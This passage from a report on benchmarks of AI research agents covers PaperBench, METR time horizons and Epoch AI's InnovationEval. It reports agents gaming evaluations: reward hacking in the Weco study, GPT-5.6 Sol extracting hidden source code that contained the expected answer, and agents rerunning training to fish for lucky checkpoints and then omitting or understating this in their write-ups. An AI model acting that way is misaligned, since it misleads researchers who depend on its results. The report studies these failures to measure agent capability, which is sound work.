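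The judge's accuracy varied by type of requirement. It scored 0.94 on results, 0.82 on execution and 0.72 on code. Code scored lowest because it is hard to tell whether a program is correct by reading it. The agents earned nearly all their points for code, so their totals depend on the judge's least reliable decisions.

### The first scores and the comparison with PhDs

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average in the main test, 21.0 percent. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2 percent, and the other four models scored below 10. Most of the models often quit early, reporting that they had finished or had met a problem they could not solve. Starace and colleagues then tried a scaffold that prevented agents from quitting and told them to take one step at a time. This scaffold reversed the ranking of the two models, with o1 rising to 24.4 percent and Claude falling to 16.1.

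For the human baseline, OpenAI hired eight people who had or were working towards a PhD in machine learning. They made three attempts at each of four papers, working part-time, and could use AI assistants. After a week, only the person with the best attempt at each paper continued, for up to three more weeks. The recorded hours include time when experiments ran unattended.

Starace and colleagues graded o1's work after 1, 3, 6, 12 and 36 hours. The model was ahead of the human participants at first, but it made most of its progress in the first hour and its scores then stayed nearly flat. The humans started slowly, perhaps because they were still reading the papers, and moved ahead after 24 hours. On the three papers they worked on for 48 hours, they averaged 41.4 percent, against 26.6 percent for o1.

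The pattern resembles RE-Bench, where agents also led early and people caught up later. But the human score comes from the best of three attempts, while o1's is an average over repeated runs, which favours the humans. With only three papers, it is hard to say how much of the 15-point gap would remain in a like-for-like comparison.

### Replication in 2026

Newer agents still differ in whether they use the time they are given. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to work for a set time on 222 tasks, three of them PaperBench papers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished within 5 percent of the requested time in 63 percent of its runs, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did so in only 4 percent. Fable kept closer to the requested time on open-ended work such as PaperBench than on other tasks.

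*PAPERBENCHX* (2026) extends replication to other sciences. On 93 tasks, GPT-6 Astra earned 59 percent of the available marks on average, in about six hours per task. It passed 90 percent, the threshold for a full reproduction, on only 13 of them. It earned 73 percent of the marks for modeling, 69 percent for execution and 53 percent for validation. These categories don't match PaperBench's exactly, but the steep drop in marks from writing code to running it seems to have largely disappeared. The remaining failures are smaller but numerous, and a few of them can keep a replication from being complete.

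Agents do better when they start with the original code. In CORE-Bench, an older test, they get a paper's code and have to reproduce its results. According to the survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), the best score on the hardest tasks rose from 21 percent in 2024 to 78 percent with a model from late 2025, and the maintainers declared the benchmark solved.

### AIRS-Bench and FML-bench

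Two newer benchmarks test whether agents can improve on published work. AIRS-Bench has 20 tasks from recent papers, each with a dataset, a metric and the best published result. Agents get no starter code and have 24 hours with one GPU to train a model and predict answers for a hidden test. A score of 0 is the worst result any tested agent has had on the task, and 1 is the best published result, according to *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026).

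The scale is logarithmic, so the same gain in accuracy counts for more near 100 percent. If the worst agent on a task gets 50 percent of answers right and the best paper gets 90, an agent that gets 80 percent has covered three quarters of the distance but scores only 0.57. The scale uses error rates, which here are 50, 10 and 20 percent respectively, so the agent's score is log(50 ÷ 20) ÷ log(50 ÷ 10) = 0.57.

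Foster and colleagues used AIRS-Bench to study how agents choose experiments. Agents can think of far more experiments than they have time to run, so the team had a language model compare 15 candidates at each step and pick one. This raised the average score from 0.684 to 0.711. When the model could run small pilot experiments before choosing, the average reached 0.729. The team also tried running every candidate and keeping the one that did best on the validation data. This reached 0.748, without counting the extra time. Better choices among the agent's own ideas could therefore close only a small part of the gap to the published results. Most of the rest would have to come from better ideas, better code or a different way of searching.

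An agent can average below 1 and still beat the best published result on some tasks. Hambardzumyan and colleagues reported that their agent did so on 6 of the 20 tasks.

In FML-bench, agents instead start with a working research codebase and try to improve its method. *FML-bench* (2025) introduced eight such tasks, partly out of concern that Kaggle competitions reward handling data and formatting submissions more than understanding machine learning. The expanded *FML-bench* (2026) has 18 tasks in ten areas, including privacy, fairness and getting a model to forget specific data. It compares agent strategies using the same software for editing code and running experiments. Only testing a change counts as a step, so agents are not penalized for thinking longer between tests.

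### An agent that improves research agents

Since the scaffold makes such a difference, an agent that writes better scaffolds might improve research agents without a new model. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this at Weco AI, the company behind AIDE, in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. One agent repeatedly rewrote another's code, while the underlying language models stayed the same. Each new version attempted a fixed set of engineering tasks on a fixed budget, and the system kept it only if it beat the best version so far on data that the rewritten agent never saw.

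In eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, raising its score from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own commercial agent, which its staff had developed over two years, scored 0.749. Two further runs kept two and four rewrites. The final version also matched or beat the commercial agent on four outside benchmarks, including 22 MLE-bench competitions and the 18 FML-bench tasks. But progress was uneven, and a version from halfway through the run did better than the final one on MLE-bench.

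The original agent always built on its highest-scoring solution and reread its entire history at each step. The final version divides its effort among five strategies and works from a short summary, which made its prompts about a seventh as long on MLE-bench and a fiftieth as long on FML-bench. Some of the new code does nothing. For example, a rule meant to stop the agent from choosing solutions with lucky scores never changed a choice.

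Selecting for higher scores could easily have encouraged reward hacking. To check, Srikanth and colleagues had agents speed up small programs for graphics chips, then used those programs in real training runs to see whether the speedups held. Reward hacking fell from 21 of 38 cases (55 percent) to 12 (32 percent), compared with 15 (39 percent) for the commercial agent. The drop is encouraging, but the difference from the commercial agent is only three cases.

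Comparing eight days with two years makes the system look more independent than it was. It drew on years of human work, because it started from a stripped-down version of AIDE and the commercial agent did the rewriting.

For such gains to accelerate, each improved agent would also have to be better at improving agents. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by having the halfway version do the rewriting in three new runs and the commercial agent do it in three others. Final scores averaged 0.780 with the halfway version and 0.782 with the commercial agent. With so few runs, they could not tell whether either was better, and they judged a decisive test too expensive.

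## METR's time horizons: how long a task agents can complete

RE-Bench, MLE-bench and PaperBench each have their own scale, so gains on one are not directly comparable with gains on another. The scales also have practical ceilings, and Claude Opus 4.6 nearly reached the one on RE-Bench. METR's time horizon puts models from different years on a single scale. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long humans take to do it, that the model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50 percent.

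### From timed people to a curve

The method needs tasks of very different lengths. For the original paper of March 2025, Kwa and colleagues assembled about 170. Of these, 66 are single steps from a software developer's day, which take up to 30 seconds. Most of the others come from HCAST, a METR collection of software tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours. The last seven are the RE-Bench tasks, which count as eight hours each. Five examples show the range:

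| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Rewrite part of a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs about 30 times faster on a graphics chip |

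METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks and times them. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the durations of its successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than the ordinary average does. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the human time is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half.

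The agent then attempts each task several times, now six, because the same model may succeed on one run and fail on the next. METR counts each of the roughly one thousand runs as a success or a failure. On an RE-Bench task, success means reaching the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking and normally count a run as a failure if they find it. METR also gives less weight to tasks that resemble one another. For example, nine versions of one problem each get a weight of one third, so together they count as much as three unrelated tasks.

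The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that statisticians often use for probabilities, to the agent's results:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s* × log₂(*h* ÷ *t*)))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, and *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, the task length at which the fitted curve crosses 50 percent. The term log₂(*h* ÷ *t*) is the number of times the task's length would have to double to reach that horizon. The slope *s* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A program finds the values of *h* and *s* that best match the recorded successes and failures. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80 percent.

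### A worked example

For example, an agent with a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.6 has even odds of success on an 8-hour task. Each halving of the task's length multiplies those odds by e^0.6, or about 1.82, and each doubling divides them by the same factor. On a 2-hour task, which is two halvings shorter, the odds are 3.3 to 1 in favour, a success rate of about 77%. On a 32-hour task, which is two doublings longer, they are 3.3 to 1 against, a success rate of about 23%.

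An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1. Reaching those odds takes ln 4 ÷ 0.6, or about 2.3, halvings of the task length, which shortens it from 8 hours to 1.6 hours. This agent's 80% horizon is therefore about a fifth of its 50% horizon.

Real agents are similar to this one. The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The first is 5.5 times the second, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.56. Across the models in the original paper, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. An agent that completes two-hour tasks half the time therefore reaches an 80% success rate only on tasks of 20 to 30 minutes.

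Both horizons come from a single fitted curve with two adjustable numbers, so they are not independent measurements. A January 2026 METR note on the method's limits points out that improving on very hard tasks can lower an agent's 80% horizon. Suppose the agent in the example gets better at 32-hour tasks, succeeding 30 percent of the time instead of 23, while its results on 2-hour tasks barely change. The best-fitting curve is now flatter, with a 50% horizon of about 10 hours and a slope of about 0.5, and the 80% horizon drops from 1.6 hours to 1.5.

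Nobody can tell from horizon data whether an agent's chance of making a fatal mistake stays fixed or rises during a task, because each task has only one length and nobody sees how the agent would have done on a longer version. If the chance were fixed for each minute's worth of human work and the same for every task, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, which is more than METR finds. But the chance may differ between tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) proves that fixed chances which vary from task to task can produce METR's curve whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for GPT-5. A chance that rises during the task can produce exactly the same curve.

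### The trend and its revisions

Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizon of each leading model against its release date. With the horizons on a logarithmic scale, the points lie close to a straight line, so the horizon grows by roughly the same factor each year. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, has a horizon of 2 seconds, and its o3, released in 2025, has one of 110 minutes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's public data, estimates a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023.

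In the original paper, the doubling time of the best agents' horizon was 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues noted that the pace might have picked up since 2024. That suggestion rested on only six models, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, but later estimates supported it. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt calculated separate figures for 2024 and 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. METR published its own revision, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026, and a further update came out in November.

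| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| ryan_greenblatt | 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| ryan_greenblatt | 2025, to August | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | After 2023 | About 130 days | 7 times |
| November 2026 update | Recent leading models | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

Time Horizon 1.1 uses the original method on a larger set of tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists 228 of them: 157 from HCAST, five from RE-Bench and the 66 very short ones. METR's *february 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that METR wanted longer tasks because most of the original ones had taken contractors eight hours or less. For the new version, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. The others were no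 longer available, needed special software or had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error.

*METR Time Horizons* also gives a reason to expect the faster pace to end. It attributes that pace to a surge in spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward its successes. This spending can grow very fast while it is a small part of a company's computing budget, but once it is a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the budget. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, and METR's November figures show no sign of one yet.

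### Too few tasks that agents fail

Evaluators can estimate the task length at which success falls to 50 percent only if the agent fails often enough. Suppose the longest tasks with plenty of data take 8 hours, and an agent succeeds on 70 percent of them. With a slope of 0.6, the curve reaches 50 percent at about 21 hours. At 80 percent success, the horizon would be about 40 hours. A few lucky runs, or one or two faulty tasks, can therefore nearly double the result.

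This happened to METR's suite over the winter of 2025–26. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A contributor to the forum discussion *how to game the metr plot* argued that there were not enough data for reliable conclusions. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that she did not take the number literally because the suite had few very long tasks and the model could already do most of the tasks in it.

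All the same, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, treated the result as evidence that she had been too cautious. In January, her median forecast for the best horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and she gave a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. Within weeks, the best horizon had already reached half her median.

Most of the uncertainty in the models' horizons comes from the choice of tasks, which all models share. A suite that happens to contain unusually easy tasks will raise every model's horizon together. The two Claude models can therefore be compared more reliably than you would expect from how much their intervals overlap. For the same reason, Kwa and colleagues are more confident about the slope of the trend than about any single model's position on it.

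The choice of statistical method also began to matter more. In March 2026 METR corrected an error in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. According to a METR note that month, the correction lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent and had less effect on older ones. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results page and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

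A month and a half later, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and could not settle on a number at all. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon depended on how METR counted such runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
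|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Excluding the runs removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval in the middle row is so wide. METR (2026) did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

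### Longer tasks in November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's results on TH2, an extended set of tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), TH2 adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite and others that are more open-ended. Agents still did poorly on the tasks that call for judgment, but the exponential trend continued on verifiable tasks. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing the technology news site The Information, reports that the doubling time was about 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

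If a working week means 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra reached the upper end of Cotra's forecast more than a month early. The comparison is only approximate because her forecast was about the old suite.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | Original suite |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | About 4 minutes | Time Horizon 1.1 |
| o3 | 2025 | 110 minutes | Original suite |
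| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | Original suite |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | Original suite |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | About 12 hours | Time Horizon 1.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week | TH2 |

TH2 solves the shortage of hard tasks, but paying several experts to spend weeks on each task is slow and expensive, and Faisal notes that most of its human completion times are estimates. The newest and fastest doubling time therefore depends more on estimates than the earlier ones did.

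### Is the growth exponential?

METR fits an exponential trend because an exponential matched the horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a certain date. METR also considered a trend that levels off. The early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential, so one cannot tell from the data where the levelling would begin until it has begun.

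The additional data in Time Horizon 1.1 did not settle which trend the horizons follow. The forum post *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compares four trend models fitted to those results. All four predict the existing data about equally well but give very different forecasts. The post supports METR's main conclusion but disputes the extrapolation, because small differences in the assumed trend soon produce large differences in the forecast. From Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, a horizon of one working month (167 hours) is 3.8 doublings away. Agents would reach it in spring 2028 if each doubling took seven months, and in spring 2027 if each took 3.6. Kwa and colleagues, extrapolating in 2025 from the slower trend, had expected it between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

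Errors in the absolute level of the horizons matter less for such dates. If every measured horizon were ten times too long, the true horizons would lag by 3.3 doublings, or 23 months at the old pace and 12 at the new one.

### Guessed times and failed attempts

When too few people complete a task, METR uses an expert's estimate of the human time instead of a measurement. It did this for 21 tasks in the original paper and, according to Nguyen and Fithian, for 29 percent of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1. That percentage understates the problem for longer tasks, because it includes tasks that take seconds, on which people can easily be timed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* counts 96 measured times among the 162 tasks from HCAST and RE-Bench, so 41 percent of these longer tasks have estimates. Cotra adds that estimates are most common for the longest tasks, which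 determine the horizons of the best models.

Uniform errors would have little effect on the trend. If the experts' guesses made every task look twice as long as it is, every horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same. Errors that grow with the length of the task are more serious. Suppose the guesses are right for 10-hour tasks, but tasks estimated at 40 hours really take 20. An agent whose measured horizon rose from 10 hours to 40 would then have doubled its true horizon only once.

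Leaving out failed human attempts when estimating task length makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, so agents get too little credit for completing them. In the original paper, only 286 of 558 human attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026), a reanalysis, measured how much these problems matter. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, which would turn a 12-hour horizon into one of 15 to 18 hours. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the margins of error by 14 percent. If METR's contractors as a group differed in speed from typical experts by as much as individuals differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 either way, and 12 hours could mean anything from 5 to 28. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent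 in every version of the analysis.

METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make the human times for those tasks shorter than an average expert would need. Horizons would then have been growing even faster than METR's figures show. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and asked METR for the data.

The choice of experts has a larger effect on the absolute level of the horizon. If the 5- to 18-fold gap between METR's contractors and the maintainers of its code held more widely, a task that takes a contractor 12 hours would take a maintainer 40 minutes to 2.4 hours. METR accepts that its times probably overstate how long professionals need in their everyday jobs. The official horizon is therefore several times too long for deciding whether to give a job to an agent or an experienced colleague.

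### Whether every doubling is equally hard

METR's formula treats each doubling of human time as the same increase in difficulty, whether from 3 minutes to 6 or from 3 hours to 6. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption using 26 AI systems' results on the 228 tasks. They replaced the straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve that can bend to fit the data, and used the same curve for all the systems. Their fuller model also allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty.

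They compared the methods by fitting each to four fifths of the data and predicting the rest, repeating this five times with a different fifth held out. The spline predicted better. In its fit, difficulty rises steadily with human time over most of the range but, surprisingly, hardly at all between about 2 and 30 minutes. An agent that can do 3-minute tasks therefore needs only a small improvement to do 30-minute tasks, but a much larger one to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

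METR had already considered splines. The January note on the method's limits recommends them as an improvement but explains that METR wanted a method people could easily understand. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR researchers tried fitting a separate spline for each model, but this did not beat the simple curve. Sharing the curve among all 26 systems probably helped, because a separate spline is fitted to only one model's results.

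The flat stretch mostly affects the middle of METR's chart. GPT-4's horizon of 4 minutes lies inside it, and o3's 110 minutes lies beyond it. The climb between them was partly easy, which may account for some of the apparent acceleration after 2023. All the leading models since o3 have horizons well above 30 minutes, where the relationship is close to a straight line again, so the finding does not account for the growth in 2025 and 2026. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential trend either. They point out that METR does not use release dates to calculate the horizons, so the method cannot have created the trend.

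A similar defence applies to the logistic formula. One commenter on *how to game the metr plot* observes that other curves fit the relation between success and task length about as well, and that they also produce exponential growth in time horizons.

### Clean tasks

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and they require no prior context. Much real work has none of these features. The journalism site Transformer published a critique along these lines, *Against the METR graph*, which objects to readers taking the chart as a sign that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

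To check how much realism matters, Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether resources are limited or the environment changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both and did not plateau on the messier half. The check is limited because even the messier tasks were clean enough for a program to score.

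METR also applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real repairs to large open-source projects such as the web framework Django. The horizon doubled about every 70 days there, compared with 143 days for models from the same period on METR's own tasks. The faster growth may be partly an artefact of the human times for SWE-bench, which are guesses at how long a maintainer would take and may be especially low for the easier repairs.

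METR later compared several other fields and again found exponential growth, though from different starting points. The critic replied on Transformer that this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the other benchmarks also use unrealistic tasks and guesses of how long they take humans, and AI companies train their models heavily on all of them. Comparing the benchmarks would not cancel out errors they all share.

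The critic is right that these comparisons are not independent, and more benchmarks of the same kind would not help much. Data on everyday work would be a better test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses figures published by OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons on real work inside those companies are far shorter than METR's trend implies. This fits METR's own warning about messy tasks. A chart of clean tasks can accurately show how fast agents are improving at those tasks and still greatly overstate what they can do in an office.

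### What a horizon does not mean

METR stresses that a horizon does not measure how long an agent can work unattended. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can do any intellectual work that takes a person two hours. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude, so an agent with a horizon of hours in programming might have one of minutes or seconds elsewhere.

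METR also says that a horizon of 8 hours, the length of a working day, would not mean AI could automate every job. Most jobs require context that a newcomer lacks, involve other people, and produce work that no algorithm can score.

METR has not measured every model. It has limited staff, and a full evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. When METR last updated its list of missing results, the list included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. If the chart shows no new high for a month or two, that may only mean that METR has not finished testing.

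On tasks at its 80% horizon, an agent still fails one time in five, which is too often for work that nobody checks. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, but for the agent in the worked example, whose 50% horizon is 8 hours, the formula would give about two and a half minutes. Measuring a 99% horizon properly would take a great many very short tasks with almost no faults in them. If 1% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent could score at most 99%.

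## Inventing a new training method: InnovationEval and ResearchGym

METR's tasks have clear goals, and PaperBench gives the agent a method to rebuild. Researchers who improve AI systems also have to invent new methods. Epoch AI tests this ability with InnovationEval, whose first results came out in October 2026. The agent gets a problem that a recent paper solved, but not the paper, and Epoch AI compares the agent's improvement with the paper's. ResearchGym, from February 2026, is a similar benchmark with five papers and much smaller budgets.

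### The method to match

InnovationEval uses Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) as its target method. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced SDPO, which trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as programming exercises.

In the usual approach, the model attempts each problem several times, and training makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. One such method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), gives each attempt a credit equal to its reward minus the group's average. If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each pass gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. Every token in an attempt gets the same credit, so if one wrong line makes a fifty-line program fail, GRPO penalizes all fifty lines. If all eight attempts fail, every credit is zero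 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

A failed program usually produces an error message or a list of failed tests, which GRPO ignores. With SDPO, the model reads the problem again together with this feedback and goes back over its first attempt. It writes nothing new. For each token, the training software calculates how much the feedback changes the model's opinion of its own choice:

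credit for a token = ln(probability with feedback ÷ probability without feedback)

In one of Hübotter and colleagues' examples, the model writes a function that lists the numbers from 1 to *n*, and the feedback says that the list should not include *n*. Suppose the model gave the token that wrongly extends the list a probability of 0.8 before seeing the feedback and 0.08 after. That token's credit is ln(0.08/0.8), or about −2.3, while tokens that the feedback doesn't affect get about zero. Training then moves the predictions the model makes without feedback towards those it makes with feedback, so the model acts as its own teacher. When the only feedback is pass or fail, the method uses a successful attempt at the same problem instead.

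A small open model scored 48.8 percent on a set of programming problems when trained with SDPO, against 41.2 percent with an improved version of GRPO. On science questions and tool use, SDPO averaged 70.2 percent and GRPO 66.6 percent. But after five hours of training, GRPO was still ahead in three of the ten combinations of model and subject, and most of the average gain came from one model's chemistry results. Hübotter and colleagues also found that two adjustments made training much more stable. One of them makes the teacher change more slowly than the model it teaches.

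### What the agents achieved

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip) to develop a new training technique that would beat a strong existing baseline. One of Hübotter and colleagues' science runs took about six hours on four chips, or 24 GPU-hours, so the budget would cover about 125 runs of that size on similar chips. The agents had no internet access, so they could not look up the answer. They had to think of ideas, write the code, interpret the results and decide when to stop.

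The strength of the baseline matters because almost any change can beat a badly tuned one. Neither agent found anything comparable to SDPO. GPT-5.6 Sol improved slightly on the baseline, apparently by copying older methods it had access to. On a generous reading, it achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain.

However, Sol's method made training much slower, and training time can greatly affect scores. In Hübotter and colleagues' chemistry results, one model trained with GRPO scored 39.7 percent after one hour and 56.7 percent after five. To make the comparison fair, Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and left out gains that came only from repeating runs. This reduced Sol's share of SDPO's gain from 35 percent to 15 percent. If SDPO's full gain were 7.6 points, as on the programming problems, Sol's share would fall from 2.7 points to 1.1. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

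### Repeating a run until it looks better

Both agents nonetheless reported improvements. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, whose scores differ by chance, and kept the good ones. Suppose a method has no effect and its score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point. On average, a single run will show no gain, but the best of ten will look about 1.5 points better than the baseline, and the best of twenty about 1.9 points better, which is a quarter of a 7.6-point gain. Each run also saves several checkpoints (copies of the model from different stages of training), and picking the best one adds more chances to get a lucky score.

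Picking the best result can be fair if it's done for every method being compared. Hübotter and colleagues also report the highest score within a time limit, but for both SDPO and GRPO, so neither method gets more help from luck, whereas the agents' reruns helped only their own methods.

In the transcripts, both agents recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and only for some of the measures, while Sol left them out of its own. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, though they cannot tell how far it reflects intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

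The write-ups also made the methods look newer and more useful than they were. Both agents described their mechanisms in detail without making clear how little those mechanisms did. They barely acknowledged earlier work, even where their own reasoning showed they had built on it. Owen and Bye found few outright falsehoods, so a reader who checked each sentence might have missed the problem. To find it, someone had to compare the write-ups with the logs and work out where the scores came from. A researcher who has to do that for every result saves much less time by delegating the work.

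### Knowing the method and still falling short

By the time Epoch AI finished its report, both companies had released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Epoch AI gave them the same task, and also ran Fable 5 again with the paper's text:

| Model | Access to the SDPO paper | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 35% of SDPO's gain, or 15% after adjustments |
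| Fable 5 | None | No gain |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably memorised | Highest score of the tests, but below SDPO's |
| Fable 5.1 | Probably memorised | Tried SDPO, abandoned it and fell short |
| Fable 5 | Given the text | Fell short |

GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of SDPO without mentioning the method. It clearly knew SDPO, since it searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. It then presented another change as its main contribution, although that change added little to its score.

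Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them. Fable 5.1's run supports this. The agent tested a method that works, got negative results and concluded that the method didn't work. A more experienced researcher might have suspected the code or the settings, especially since SDPO becomes unstable without the right adjustments. Having more good ideas would not help an agent much if it gives up on them for this reason.

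Fable 5's failure with the paper in hand shows that it could not match Hübotter and colleagues, but not that it did worse than an expert would have with the same budget. In the runs with newer models, the task still asked for a new technique, which may have discouraged a faithful copy of SDPO, and nobody gave human experts the same task. People also find replication hard. In the PaperBench study, even the best human attempts earned less than a tenth of the marks for reproducing results.

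Passing the original test is also harder than matching an ordinary researcher. Epoch AI chose a paper that had succeeded, while most research ideas fail and never become papers. Comparing one agent's attempt with SDPO is a little like comparing one expert's attempt with the best of many. The test also had only one target paper and too few runs to give a reliable success rate. The agents might have done better on another paper, or in another run on the same one.

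Newer models will need a new target, since this one is probably in their training data. They are also somewhat stronger. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-5.6 Sol scores 162, Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-6 Astra 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale. On the index's software engineering scale, Fable 5.1 is ahead of Astra, 167 to 164, yet Astra got further with SDPO. That might be luck, or it might mean that making a training method work takes more than software engineering skill. Owen and Bye describe recent progress as exceptionally fast and believe models from a year earlier would have done far worse on the task.

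### ResearchGym: removing the answer from the code

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) covers more topics than InnovationEval but tests older models. It started with 1,387 papers that leading conferences had singled out in 2025. Automated filters cut these to 90, and the researchers chose five. These cover learning new categories without forgetting old ones, processing text about materials, matching pictures with captions, explaining predictions about data that change over time, and reusing past experience in reinforcement learning.

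For each of the five papers, Garikaparthi and colleagues took the code published with it, deleted the paper's own method, and kept the data, the scoring scripts and the older methods used for comparison. They put the deleted method back to confirm that it still produced roughly the published scores, and checked that the version for agents contained no hints of it. Agents could search the web, but only for material from before October 2024, and the team blocked 160 web addresses related to the papers.

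An agent running GPT-5 made three attempts at each of the five tasks, with 12 hours, one GPU and $10 for language model use per attempt. It beat the best of the older methods in its folder in only one of the 15 attempts (6.7 percent). The tasks have 39 parts, most of which test the method on another dataset or in another setting. The agent completed 26.5 percent of these parts on average.

Garikaparthi and colleagues report scores as a share of the published result, which can make poor work look good. On the task of learning without forgetting, the older method gets 86.8 percent of answers right, the published method 88.0 and the agent's best attempt 80.4. The agent reached 91 percent of the published score but did worse than the older method it started from. On RE-Bench's scale, where the starting solution gets 0 and the reference solution gets 1, it would have scored about −5.

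Scores stopped rising after about nine hours, and the agents spent most of the remaining time on retries, debugging and similar experiments. Giving the best attempt at each task another 12 hours and $10 did not produce better results. As the record of a run grew, the agent made more mistakes with its tools and lost track of what it had tried.

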